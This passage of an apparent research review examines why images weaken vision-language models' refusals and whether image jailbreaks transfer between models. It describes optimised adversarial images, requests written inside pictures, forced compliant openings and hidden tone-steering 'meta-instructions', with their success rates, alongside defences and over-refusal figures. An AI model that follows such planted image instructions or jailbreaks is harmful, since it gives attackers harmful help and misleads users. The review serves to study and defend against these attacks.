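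Here v_a is one of the m image vectors and t_b one of the n text vectors. With the penalty, LLaVA's unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on a test that paired harmful requests with related photographs, but hardly changed on Gong and colleagues' pictures of written requests (59.0% to 58.8%). The average over seven tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The original language model, given text alone, averaged 12.4%. The penalty therefore recovered only about 15% of the lost safety, though it narrowed the gap without closing it completely.

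The penalty generally helped most when the harmful request was in the typed text and the picture only accompanied it. That makes sense if LLaVA's text-based refusals still work but the picture interferes with them. When the request is in the picture and the typed text is harmless, there is less to trigger those refusals. One exception is ShareGPT4V, another open model, where the same penalty lowered the rate for requests written in pictures from 46.9% to 35.1%.

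### Refusals lost through visual tuning

Safety training could also weaken earlier, when developers train a language model to discuss pictures. This step, called visual instruction tuning, updates LLaVA's language model on examples that almost always reward an answer, so the model may gradually lose its tendency to refuse.

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh et al., 2024) compared three VLMs with the language models they were built from. Each model received 40 questions on eight prohibited topics, asked plainly and with each of four known text jailbreaks. The VLMs received every prompt twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a blank one. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers by hand and found that each VLM gave harmful answers more often than its language model. LLaVA-1.5 produced 6% more harmful content than Vicuna on the plain questions and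 27.5% more with the jailbreaks.

But the VLMs always had a picture, so the comparison can't separate lasting damage from the immediate effect of an image. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave identical text to both kinds of model, with no picture at all. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker:

| Language model → VLM | Plain harmful requests | Requests with an instruction to agree | Unsafe questions from XSTest |
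|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 69.4% → 78.3% | 9.5% → 26.5% |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 49.8% → 74.2% | 5.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 0% → 19.0% | 7.5% → 22.5% | 3.0% → 16.5% |

Visual tuning therefore weakens refusals even when the conversation contains no image. For LLaVA, the effect on plain harmful requests is small. The smaller LLaVA also answered 91% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 74% for Vicuna. The tuning seems to have made it more compliant in general.

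Harmful examples in the training data explain only part of this. Zong and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's data, then retrained the model without them. The smaller LLaVA's rate on the unsafe XSTest questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still above Vicuna's 9.5%. Lee, Kim and colleagues filtered both the text and the pictures in LLaVA's data before tuning Llama-2-Chat on it (*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, 2024), but the success rate of harmful text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%.

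It is unclear whether the models lose only their tendency to refuse or other abilities too. Lee and colleagues found little change in their model's other language skills, but Zong and colleagues found that the smaller LLaVA averaged 49.0 on two general language tests, compared with 55.5 for Vicuna.

Lee and colleagues also froze layers 6 to 14 during visual tuning, because earlier work had linked these layers to refusals. This reduced the loss of safety more than freezing other layers did. Most of the improvement was on text, which suggests that forgetting isn't the whole problem, because protecting those layers should then have helped with pictures too.

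MiniGPT-4's unsafe answers are also hard to explain by forgetting, because its developers kept its language model fixed. It gave unsafe answers to 54.4% of prompts in Yang and colleagues' tests, and their penalty on the modality gap lowered this to 30.1%. The exact figures are uncertain because some of MiniGPT-4's training data was missing and the model couldn't follow the instructions in two other tests.

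### Safety data with and without pictures

If forgetting were the main cause, more safety training on text should restore refusals for pictures too. Zong and colleagues tested this by training the smaller LLaVA-1.5 further on two kinds of safety data. One contained only text. The other was the training part of VLGuard, with 2,000 pictures and about 3,000 questions and answers. They added the same 5,000 ordinary examples to each, and measured how often attacks succeeded afterwards:

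| Added safety data | Text requests with an instruction to agree | Harmful pictures | Requests written in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| Text only | 8.9% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| With pictures | 13.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

Training on text data largely restored refusals of text requests but did little for requests written in pictures. Models therefore fail to refuse requests in pictures mostly because safety training never covered them, which fits the modality gap better than forgetting. A fairly small amount of data can fix this, at least for pictures like these.

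Lee and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they mixed VLGuard's data into visual tuning. The attack success rate fell from 96.2% to 3.1% with pictures, but only from 54.4% to 44.8% with text. When they added the same data after visual tuning instead, both rates fell below 1%, but the model refused 73% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 20%. The original Llama-2-Chat had refused 68% of them, so the added training restored the original model's excessive caution along with its safety.

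More recent models probably still have gaps in coverage, as Azulay and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest.

### Delayed safety awareness

A refusal usually comes in the first few words of an answer. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work on text which found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, and that supplying the opening of a refusal can make even a model without this training behave safely. An agreeable opening can have the opposite effect, as Rahmatullaev and colleagues showed by writing agreement into the start of Phi-3.5-Vision's replies. An image could have a similar effect by making such an opening more likely.

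*SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbroken VLMs often give harmful instructions and then warn that the activity is dangerous or illegal, a pattern it calls delayed safety awareness. In answers from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, safety-related words clustered at the beginning and end. When the researchers forced a harmful opening, these words shifted towards the end. They concluded that the models can recognise the danger but that something suppresses this ability while they generate an answer.

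To bring it back, they trained a soft prompt of four vectors and left the model's weights unchanged. After every 16 tokens of an answer, the method temporarily adds the soft prompt, and a classifier checks the resulting hidden state for signs of harm. If it finds them, the soft prompt stays in place and steers the model towards a refusal. The attack success rates without and with this method were:

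| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Requests written in pictures | 74.9% → 2.6% | 26.6% → 0.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2% → 12.7% | 13.2% → 1.3% |
| SPA-VL, a third set of harmful requests | 45.6% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 0.4% |
| Optimised picture | 86.6% → 4.4% | 97.4% → 8.0% |

With two other attacks included, the average fell from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL. LLaVA's refusals of ordinary questions rose only from 2.3% to 3.7%.

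A model can therefore still refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, but this doesn't prove that it was aware of the danger all along. The researchers trained the soft prompt on half-finished harmful answers followed by refusals, so they may have taught the models something new. The models could also be imitating texts about dangerous activities, which often end with a disclaimer. A better test would be to interrupt the answer with an untrained prompt, such as a neutral question about what the model had just written, and check whether the model then refused.

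Another of their results suggests that recognising harm isn't enough to make a model refuse. When they trained the soft prompt only to make harmful and harmless hidden states distinguishable, LLaVA's average attack success rate over four tests fell only from 78.4% to 74.7%. Training it only to produce refusals lowered the rate to 19.7%, and combining the two objectives lowered it to 6.2%.

### Attention to safety instructions

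Developers often put safety instructions in the system prompt. A model uses these instructions through attention, which determines how much each new token draws on each earlier one. The attention weights for a token sum to 1, so if an image takes a larger share, less remains for the rest of the input. Li and colleagues found that successful image attacks reduced attention to the system prompt by 80%, and their experiments suggest that this drop helps cause the harmful answers.

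If neglected instructions were the main problem, repeating them near the user's question should help. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a written reminder to answer responsibly lowered LLaVA's attack success rate from 72% to 10% on requests that depended on a picture, but only from 34% to 32% on text requests with a blank picture. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-VL, a similar reminder lowered the success rate of requests written in pictures from 26.6% to 4.6%, but barely changed that of an optimised picture (97.4% to 95.4%). Neglected instructions may therefore explain some failures with ordinary pictures.

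*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) studied the opposite problem, where safety instructions make a VLM decline to answer questions about a picture. The instructions shifted hidden states towards refusal late in the model's processing, but the picture influenced the output throughout. Suppressing the representations linked to refusal made the models answer from the picture again. Refusing and understanding a picture therefore seem to be partly separate processes, which would explain how a model can understand a harmful request in an image and still not refuse it.

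### Adversarial inputs

The fifth explanation has little to do with how a model learned to refuse. Image classifiers have adversarial inputs too, although they have no refusals to lose. Each colour value has only a tiny effect on the output, but an attacker can choose all the changes so that their effects add up. For a small perturbation limit ε, the largest possible reduction in the attacker's error L is approximately

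$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

An input image for LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values. If changing each one within the limit raised the log-probability of the target reply by just 0.0001, the changes together would raise it by about 34, which multiplies the probability by roughly 5 × 10¹⁴. Adding the effects like this is an approximation that breaks down for larger changes, but it shows why no single pixel needs to matter much. With random noise, most of the effects cancel out instead.

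Ordinary safety training doesn't search for the worst possible picture, so it gives little protection against an attacker who does. A differentiable network isn't necessarily easy to attack. One that ignored its input would have no adversarial images, and Mądry and colleagues made classifiers more resistant by training them on such images. A model that withstood strong image optimisation after only ordinary safety training would be evidence against this explanation.

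The evidence so far supports this explanation, including the finding that Phi-3.5-Vision's safety training failed almost completely against an optimised image. Zong and colleagues also found that, even after safety training with images, white-box image attacks made their models more harmful, though still safer than the original models.

### Ordinary and optimised pictures

The other four explanations can account for failures with pictures that nobody has optimised. These failures make up most of the problem for LLaVA. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it gave unsafe answers 68.3% of the time with related photographs and 59.1% with pictures optimised by a version of Qi and colleagues' method, so the optimisation gave an attacker no advantage.

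In Tang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-VL, harmful requests without optimisation succeeded between 1.5% and 26.6% of the time, but an optimised image succeeded 97.4% of the time. Better safety training can evidently prevent many ordinary failures yet leave a model almost defenceless against gradient-optimised images.

The two kinds of failure overlap, however. When Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA with an image encoder that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial images, unsafe answers fell from 59.1% to 44.9% with optimised pictures and from 68.3% to 56.2% with ordinary photographs. An encoder that is less sensitive to small changes in an image may also disturb the language model less in general.

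### Which explanations apply to meta-instructions?

A meta-instruction doesn't need to bypass a refusal, so the loss of refusals can't explain why it works. A model that had kept every refusal from its text training could still describe a share-price chart too optimistically. Visual tuning might still matter if, as Zhang and colleagues conjecture, it suppresses instruction-following that an altered image then restores.

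The modality gap helps an attacker who wants a positive tone because image vectors can take values that no text produces, which gives the attacker more ways to steer the model. The gap also blurs the line between harmful and harmless requests, but that doesn't help this attacker. Delayed safety awareness is irrelevant because a cheerful description contains no danger to notice. Attention could matter if the system prompt told the model to stay neutral and the altered picture drew attention away from that instruction.

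Adversarial inputs best explain why meta-instructions work, because an attacker can optimise for a slant just as they can for a harmful reply. If so, meta-instructions should remain about as effective after safety training that only teaches refusals. Researchers could check this by making new meta-instruction images for LLaVA before and after training it on VLGuard. Gupta and Chakraborty's results suggest the same outcome, because pictures kept influencing the output even when the model declined to answer.

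## Do these attacks work on models whose weights the attacker cannot see?

The optimised attacks described so far need the model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private for their main models. Attacks on these closed models usually depend on transfer, where an attack optimised on an open model also works on a closed one. An attack developed on LLaVA that transfers could affect almost anyone who shows pictures to a chatbot, not only people who use LLaVA.

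Transfer between models matters most for meta-instructions. Someone who plants an altered share-price chart on a website doesn't know which model each visitor will use, so the same picture has to work on many models. A jailbreaker knows the target and can try several pictures on it.

### Small gains in early tests

Qi and colleagues made jailbreak pictures on each of three open models and tried them on the other two. They measured how often the target model continued a passage in toxic language. Each model yielded four pictures with different perturbation limits, and the headline figures give only the most successful of the four for each pair of models. The last column averages all four:

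| Made on → tried on | Ordinary picture | Best of four | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 37.5% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 34.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.1% |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 11.5% |

With an ordinary picture, 9.2% of LLaVA's continuations were toxic. The best of four adversarial pictures made on MiniGPT-4 raised this to 17.9%. A picture made on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%, an increase about five times as large. The other three pictures from MiniGPT-4 produced rates of 12.3%, 11.6% and 6.5%, so one made LLaVA less toxic than the ordinary picture did. An attacker who couldn't test the pictures on the target model wouldn't know which one to use.

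The pictures transferred much better between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Both use a version of Vicuna and the same type of image encoder, while the version of LLaVA tested used Llama-2 and a different encoder. On average, pictures made on LLaVA had no effect on MiniGPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for meta-instructions. They made pictures on MiniGPT-4 with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and tried them on five other models. Each cell below gives the share of answers with the intended tone, first for unaltered pictures and then for pictures made to produce that tone:

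| Tried on | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B | 15% → 32% | 12% → 43% | 73% → 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2 7B | 26% → 44% | 5% → 35% | 69% → 86% |
| InstructBLIP | 11% → 31% | 26% → 42% | 63% → 88% |
| LLaVA | 13% → 47% | 3% → 12% | 84% → 59% |
| GPT-4o | 28% → 23% | 5% → 6% | 67% → 83% |

Each column comes from a separate set of altered pictures. The pictures meant to make LLaVA's answers neutral instead reduced its neutral answers from 84% to 59%, so this fall is not a side effect of making the model more positive.

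GPT-4o is the only closed model in the table. The positive meta-instruction made its answers slightly less positive, and the negative one had almost no effect. Neutral answers increased with the neutral one, so that attack may have worked. But anything that made GPT-4o's descriptions blander would have the same effect, and would also explain why positive answers fell. Testing GPT-4o on pictures with random noise of the same strength would help separate the two explanations.

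### The best of ten checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues tested ten checkpoints of each adversarial image, which are intermediate versions saved during the search for it, and kept the one with the highest success rate. They did this because an image can become too closely fitted to the model it was made on. But the highest of ten success rates is partly due to chance.

Suppose that a picture has no effect at all, and that LLaVA gives positive answers 13% of the time. With 60 test questions per picture, as in the main experiments, the measured rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

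$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{60}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, so this useless picture would score almost 20%. Real checkpoints of one picture resemble each other and face the same questions, so the true inflation is probably smaller.

Luck of this size can't explain the rise to 47% on LLaVA. It could explain a good part of the rise in negative answers from 3% to 12%, since by the same calculation a picture with no effect would score about 6%. On GPT-4o, positive answers fell even though the researchers had picked the best of ten.

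The transferred pictures also did surprisingly well compared with pictures made on the target itself. On LLaVA, pictures made on MiniGPT-4 produced 47% positive and 12% negative answers, compared with 41% and 5% for pictures made on LLaVA. On InstructBLIP, the negative meta-instruction reached 42% with pictures from MiniGPT-4 and only 18% with pictures made on InstructBLIP. Attacks normally lose strength on models they weren't made for. The choice of checkpoints may partly explain why these didn't, if the pictures made on the target weren't selected in the same way.

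These transfer results cover only tone. They don't show whether the answers still fitted the picture, which the definition of a meta-instruction also requires.

### Over 40 models and almost no transfer

In the largest test of transfer, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models with the same basic design as LLaVA but different encoders, language models and training data. The researchers added 18 of their own by combining six language models, including Phi-3, with three choices of image encoder. With so many related models, they could check which shared features helped a jailbreak transfer.

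They searched for a picture x that made harmful responses likely on every attacked model at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{n} \sum_{m} \log p_m\left(r_n \mid q_n, x\right)$$

Here q_n is a harmful request, r_n is a response that complies with it, and p_m is the probability that model m gives this response. The requests came from three collections: AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions whose target responses all begin with "Sure"; an edited set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model; and a much larger set that the researchers generated with language models.

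To score the pictures, the researchers gave each model requests they had not used in the search. Claude 3 Opus then rated how far the answers were both harmful and useful to someone with the harmful aim. An insult or nonsense would score poorly, even if the model hadn't refused.

In the first experiment, the researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made on, but none transferred to any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Safety training of the language model, the starting image and the set of requests made no difference to transfer either.

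Adversarial images often transfer better between classifiers when they are optimised against several models at once, so the researchers also optimised images against three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Bailey and colleagues had also found no transfer from images optimised against two models. Surprisingly, breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests that the search had so much freedom that seven extra models hardly constrained it.

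### Exceptions for nearly identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where an attack would carry over more easily. They took a model trained on LLaVA-1.5's data and three others that started from the same parts but were trained on additional data. An image made to attack the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model scored about 87.5%.

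A jailbreak image also transferred partially to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. The researchers made the image after the model had gone through its training data once. After three passes, the model's score under attack was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

In a third case, the jailbreak did not transfer between two models that started from identical parts. One model's connecting layer was trained first, with the language model fixed, before both were trained together, while the other model skipped this first stage. This difference was enough to prevent transfer, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on how image vectors enter the language model.

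Finally, the researchers attacked eight models closely related to a target model at once. The pictures worked almost as well as possible on the target, except when the target was the model whose connecting layer was trained first. An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight models closely related to GPT or Claude. A company's private model could be more exposed if it is a lightly retrained open model, because the attacker can start from the same open model.

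### Why the results don't conflict

The three studies measured different things. Qi and colleagues counted toxic continuations, but a model can become somewhat more abusive without giving useful help with a crime. Zhang and colleagues measured tone, which an image can change without overcoming any refusal. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for answers that were both harmful and useful, so an image could succeed in either of the earlier tests and fail in theirs. They describe Qi and colleagues' result as greater toxicity on other models rather than full transfer of a jailbreak.

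A small effect could also have gone unnoticed. Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores vary by about 10 percentage points in either direction on many models, even without an attack, because models sample their answers at random. The increase from 9.2% to 17.9% that Qi and colleagues found on LLaVA is smaller than that. They could measure it because they used 1,225 passages and repeated the test three times.

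Scoring can also make attacks appear to transfer when they don't. Niu and others reported in 2024 that their image jailbreaks transferred to several open models, including LLaVA. They counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with a phrase from a list of refusals, and they gave no success rates for unaltered pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the reported rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to what they saw on their own models without any attack. They also tested the example that Niu and others had used to show strong transfer, a request for a fake news article, and found that LLaVA wrote almost the same article without a picture.

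Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say that optimising the images differently might have given very different results.

### Why text jailbreaks transfer better

Optimised text had already transferred from open models to ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but optimised images failed to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because the search has many more possible images than short texts to choose from. If a huge number of images jailbreak a given model, the search will probably find one that works only because of some peculiarity of that model.

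Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal vectors. In their simplest example, a model turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w. A second model rotates the vectors by a matrix Q but computes exactly the same function:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{T}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

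Any change to x has the same effect on both models, because they give the same output for every input. But if an attacker adds a change δ to the internal vector, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. Suppose δ is the most damaging change of its length for the first model, and Q is a random rotation. The effect on the second model is then as likely to help as to harm, and its average size, relative to the effect on the first, is about

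$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, as in the smaller Vicuna, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the native input of a VLM's language model, while a picture reaches it as continuous vectors from the projector and so acts more like a change to the model's internal state. This is their answer to the objection that pixels are input too, so by the argument above, image jailbreaks should transfer as well as text ones. Whether their description of images is right can't be settled mathematically, but several of their experiments support it.

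They compared the vectors that different VLMs produced for the same pictures and found that no two models had similar vectors after the projector. They also optimised soft prompts on one language model and tested them on others. The prompts mostly failed between independently developed models, but often worked between versions of one Llama 3 model that had received different further training. Those versions had very similar internal vectors.

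In another test, they skipped the image encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer between VLMs. An outside attacker can't submit such vectors, but the result suggests the projector is the main obstacle to transfer. That would also explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between models whose connecting layers were trained differently.

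Text jailbreaks transferred much better than image jailbreaks on the same family of models. Gupta and colleagues optimised text against two Prismatic VLMs at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the target, and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. Text jailbreaks therefore don't transfer reliably either, but they can transfer completely, which no image jailbreak did in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on unrelated models.

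### A jailbreak picture that does transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report much broader transfer with an attack called UltraBreak. They made the picture on one open model, Qwen2-VL, and tried it on five other open models and three small closed ones. A language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. The table also includes the earlier attack by Wang, Ji and colleagues, which combines an optimised picture with optimised text:

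| Test | No attack | Earlier attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' questions, five open models | 40.6% | 20.0% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1% | 21.8% | 58.5% |
| Mixed requests, three closed models | 20.0% | 14.6% | 32.3% |

The earlier attack confirms that inputs optimised on one model can transfer poorly to others. It succeeded on 97.8% of Gong and colleagues' questions on Qwen2-VL, the model it was optimised on, but on the other models its success rate was lower than with no attack.

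UltraBreak raised the average on all three tests of open models. The answers were also fairly useful to an attacker, which addresses one of Schaeffer and colleagues' criticisms of earlier work. A separate scorer rated how specific and convincing the answers were from 0 to 1. On AdvBench, the average score ranged from 0.19 to 0.79 on four of the models that weren't used to make the picture, compared with 0.02 to 0.18 without an attack.

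Only part of this gain comes from the picture, because the attack also rewords the request. On AdvBench, the average success rate for four open models was 6.3% without an attack, 25.5% with the new wording alone and 57.6% with the picture added. Adding the picture to the reworded requests raised the success rate from 10.4% to 71.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, but only from 91.2% to 92.9% on LLaVA-1.6. The Qwen-VL-Chat result is therefore good evidence that the picture transfers, but the high success rate on LLaVA-1.6 is not.

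The gains on closed models were smaller. The success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging from the percentages, this test probably had only about 50 requests, so each gain is only five to seven more successes. Cui and colleagues had also removed the most harmful requests. They tested the wording and the picture separately only on open models, so it is unclear how much the picture contributed to these gains. All three closed models are small and cheap, so success on them doesn't show that the attack would work on their developers' strongest models.

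### Readable content needs no transfer

Gong and colleagues' attack, which puts the request in the picture as text, needs no gradients, and any model that can read the text receives the same request. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, its success rate on Gong and colleagues' own questions averaged 66.5% across the five open models, almost as high as UltraBreak's 71.1%, though it needs a new picture for every request. On one of the five, LLaVA-1.6, the attack reduced compliance from 80.3% of the questions with no attack to 47.9%.

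Optimised noise has to affect the target model in much the same way as the model it was made on, whereas readable text only has to be understood, after which the target's safety training determines whether it complies. Developers can improve that training without knowing anything about an attacker's gradients, and Azulay and colleagues' results suggest that some have. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore no evidence that a model would resist the other.

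### Altered pictures and current closed models

Some altered images can fool current closed models even when the attacker can't see their weights. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered images made ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, describe a different scene 77% of the time on average.

This is misperception, not a meta-instruction or a jailbreak, because the answer doesn't fit the real picture and the attack doesn't overcome a refusal. It can still mislead a user, but anyone who compares the answer with the picture can see the error.

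Attacks that make a model misread an image may transfer more easily than hidden instructions because models from different developers must interpret pictures in roughly the same way. They have no similar reason to respond alike to noise that makes one language model's answers cheerful or compliant. If that is right, success at changing what closed models recognize in an image is weak evidence that a hidden instruction would also work on them. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly on GPT-4o and found little sign of transfer for positive or negative tone, but GPT-4o is now several generations old.

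## Why have researchers mostly tested LLaVA, Phi-3 and similar open models?

Researchers have mostly tested open models because they need a model's weights to optimise an image against the model and to study how the image affects its internal activations. Outsiders can't do either with closed models. LLaVA and Phi-3 were also cheap to run, and earlier papers had already used LLaVA. These are good reasons for choosing the two models, but they don't make them typical of the systems most people use.

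### From MiniGPT-4 to Qwen

In 2023, Qi and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues first used MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, then added InstructBLIP when they revised their paper. They describe the three as open-source, instruction-following models that were publicly available at the time.

Du and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision for the 2024 version of VLMGuard, describing them as "popularly adopted public multimodal foundation models with accessible internal representations". Six of the eight authors worked at Microsoft, which may also help explain the choice of Phi-3-Vision, a Microsoft model.

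The 2026 version of VLMGuard replaced Phi-3 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and kept the smaller LLaVA-1.6. Du and colleagues also changed their main tests, which now use public collections of harmful requests with pictures and no longer include meta-instruction images. Their main results on detecting meta-instructions therefore still come from LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3.

Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, a collection of 47,524 ready-made attacks on VLMs, used neither LLaVA nor Phi-3 to make them. They used six newer open models and then tried the attacks on six closed ones:

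| Study | Open models | Role of closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, LLaVA | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, revised version | MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, LLaVA | GPT-4o, in a transfer test |
| Du and colleagues, 2024 | LLaVA-1.6, Phi-3-Vision | GPT-4V, as a rival detector |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5.4, as a rival detector |
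| Gallivanone and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in transfer tests |

Researchers also favoured Qwen in other 2026 studies. Guo and colleagues corrected the hidden states of two Qwen models and MiniCPM-o-4.5, and Cui and colleagues made their transferable jailbreak image on Qwen2-VL. Researchers still use LLaVA, but mainly for comparison. Tang and colleagues, for example, tested their soft-prompt defence on LLaVA-1.5 as well as Qwen2-VL.

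### Gradients and internal vectors

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass. Without them, an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value at a time, but each step of the search on LLaVA-1.5 would then need 338,688 queries. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 steps per picture, which would require about 677 million queries. Better estimation methods need far fewer, but a closed service may not report the probabilities that the attacker wants to change.

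Some defences also need access to a model's internals. Du and colleagues built their detector from the vectors that a VLM computes while it processes a prompt. They compared different layers, and three points within a layer, to find where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart. The best point differed between LLaVA and Phi-3. They had no access to GPT-4V's internal vectors, so they could only ask it whether each prompt was harmful.

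Many experiments on the causes of these failures also depend on open models. Guo and colleagues subtracted a direction from a model's hidden states and found that refusals returned, and Lee and colleagues froze chosen layers during training. With a closed model, an outsider can change the input and read the answer, but can't change one internal part while keeping the rest fixed.

Some experiments require a model's training data as well as its weights. Zong and colleagues could remove harmful examples from LLaVA's training data and retrain the model because the data were public. Microsoft released Phi-3's weights but used in-house safety data, so outsiders can't repeat its comparison of Phi-3.5-Vision with and without that data. This makes LLaVA more useful than Phi-3 for studying how training affects safety.

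### Known parts

The older models also have simple, well-documented parts. Qi and colleagues point out that MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, when given no picture, behave exactly like the unchanged Vicuna model inside them. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of a picture from the effect of retraining the language model, which is harder to do with LLaVA.

Phi-3 was also easy to adopt because researchers who already had tools for Llama-based models had less to rewrite. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, Microsoft gave Phi-3-mini a structure similar to Llama-2's and the same tokeniser so that software written for Llama-2 would work with it.

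### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on two 48 GB graphics cards to make and test one altered image for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 took about three and a half hours on one card, and InstructBLIP about an hour. Their main experiments covered 15 pictures and 12 meta-objectives, or 180 altered images per model:

$$180 \times (1.5 \times 2 + 3.5 + 1) = 1{,}350 \text{ card-hours}$$

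One card would take about eight weeks. A university group can wait that long, but it leaves little time for more pictures, repeated runs or larger models, which helps explain why so many results in this field are based on a few pictures.

Memory also limits the choice of model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Phi-3-Vision's weights take up about 8 GB and those of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA about 26 GB. The largest Qwen2.5-VL has 72 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 144 GB, enough to fill three 48 GB cards before any calculation begins. Computing gradients takes more memory still, because intermediate results must be kept for the backward pass. A detector that only reads internal vectors doesn't need this extra memory, so a model of that size is more practical for detection than for optimising images.

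Computing time also affects which attacks researchers study. Gallivanone and colleagues compared 13 attack methods on Qwen3.5-27B, using 50 samples, and kept those with the best balance between success and computing time. A method that took hours per image would do badly by that standard even if it nearly always worked. Their collection is meant to help groups that lack the resources to make their own attacks, but those groups will then test mostly against attacks that take less computing time.

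### Repeating an experiment

A downloaded model stays the same, while a provider can update or withdraw a closed one. Open weights therefore make it easier for one group to reuse another's work, as Du and colleagues did with material from Zhang and colleagues and from Qi and colleagues. This is efficient, but it also encourages researchers to keep testing the same models after they have stopped being typical, because new results are easiest to compare with earlier ones when the models match.

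Results can differ widely even when a model's weights are fixed, as they did between the two versions of Zhang and colleagues' study. The study also relied on ChatGPT, a closed service, so repeating it exactly requires the original data and judgements as well as LLaVA's weights. Open weights still help, because someone could rerun the pictures from both versions on the same LLaVA with one scoring method and find out what caused the differences.

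The terms of use for closed services are another obstacle. Providers usually forbid users to bypass safeguards without permission and can suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests. This makes large or repeated experiments riskier, though researchers have still tested closed models.

### How Microsoft trained Phi-3 to refuse

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for the Phi-3 text models, including Phi-3-mini, the language model inside Phi-3-Vision. Microsoft collected safety examples, trained the models on them together with ordinary examples, and measured the results. It gave the most promising versions to an independent red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft then made new training examples to address the weaknesses the team found, and repeated the cycle several times.

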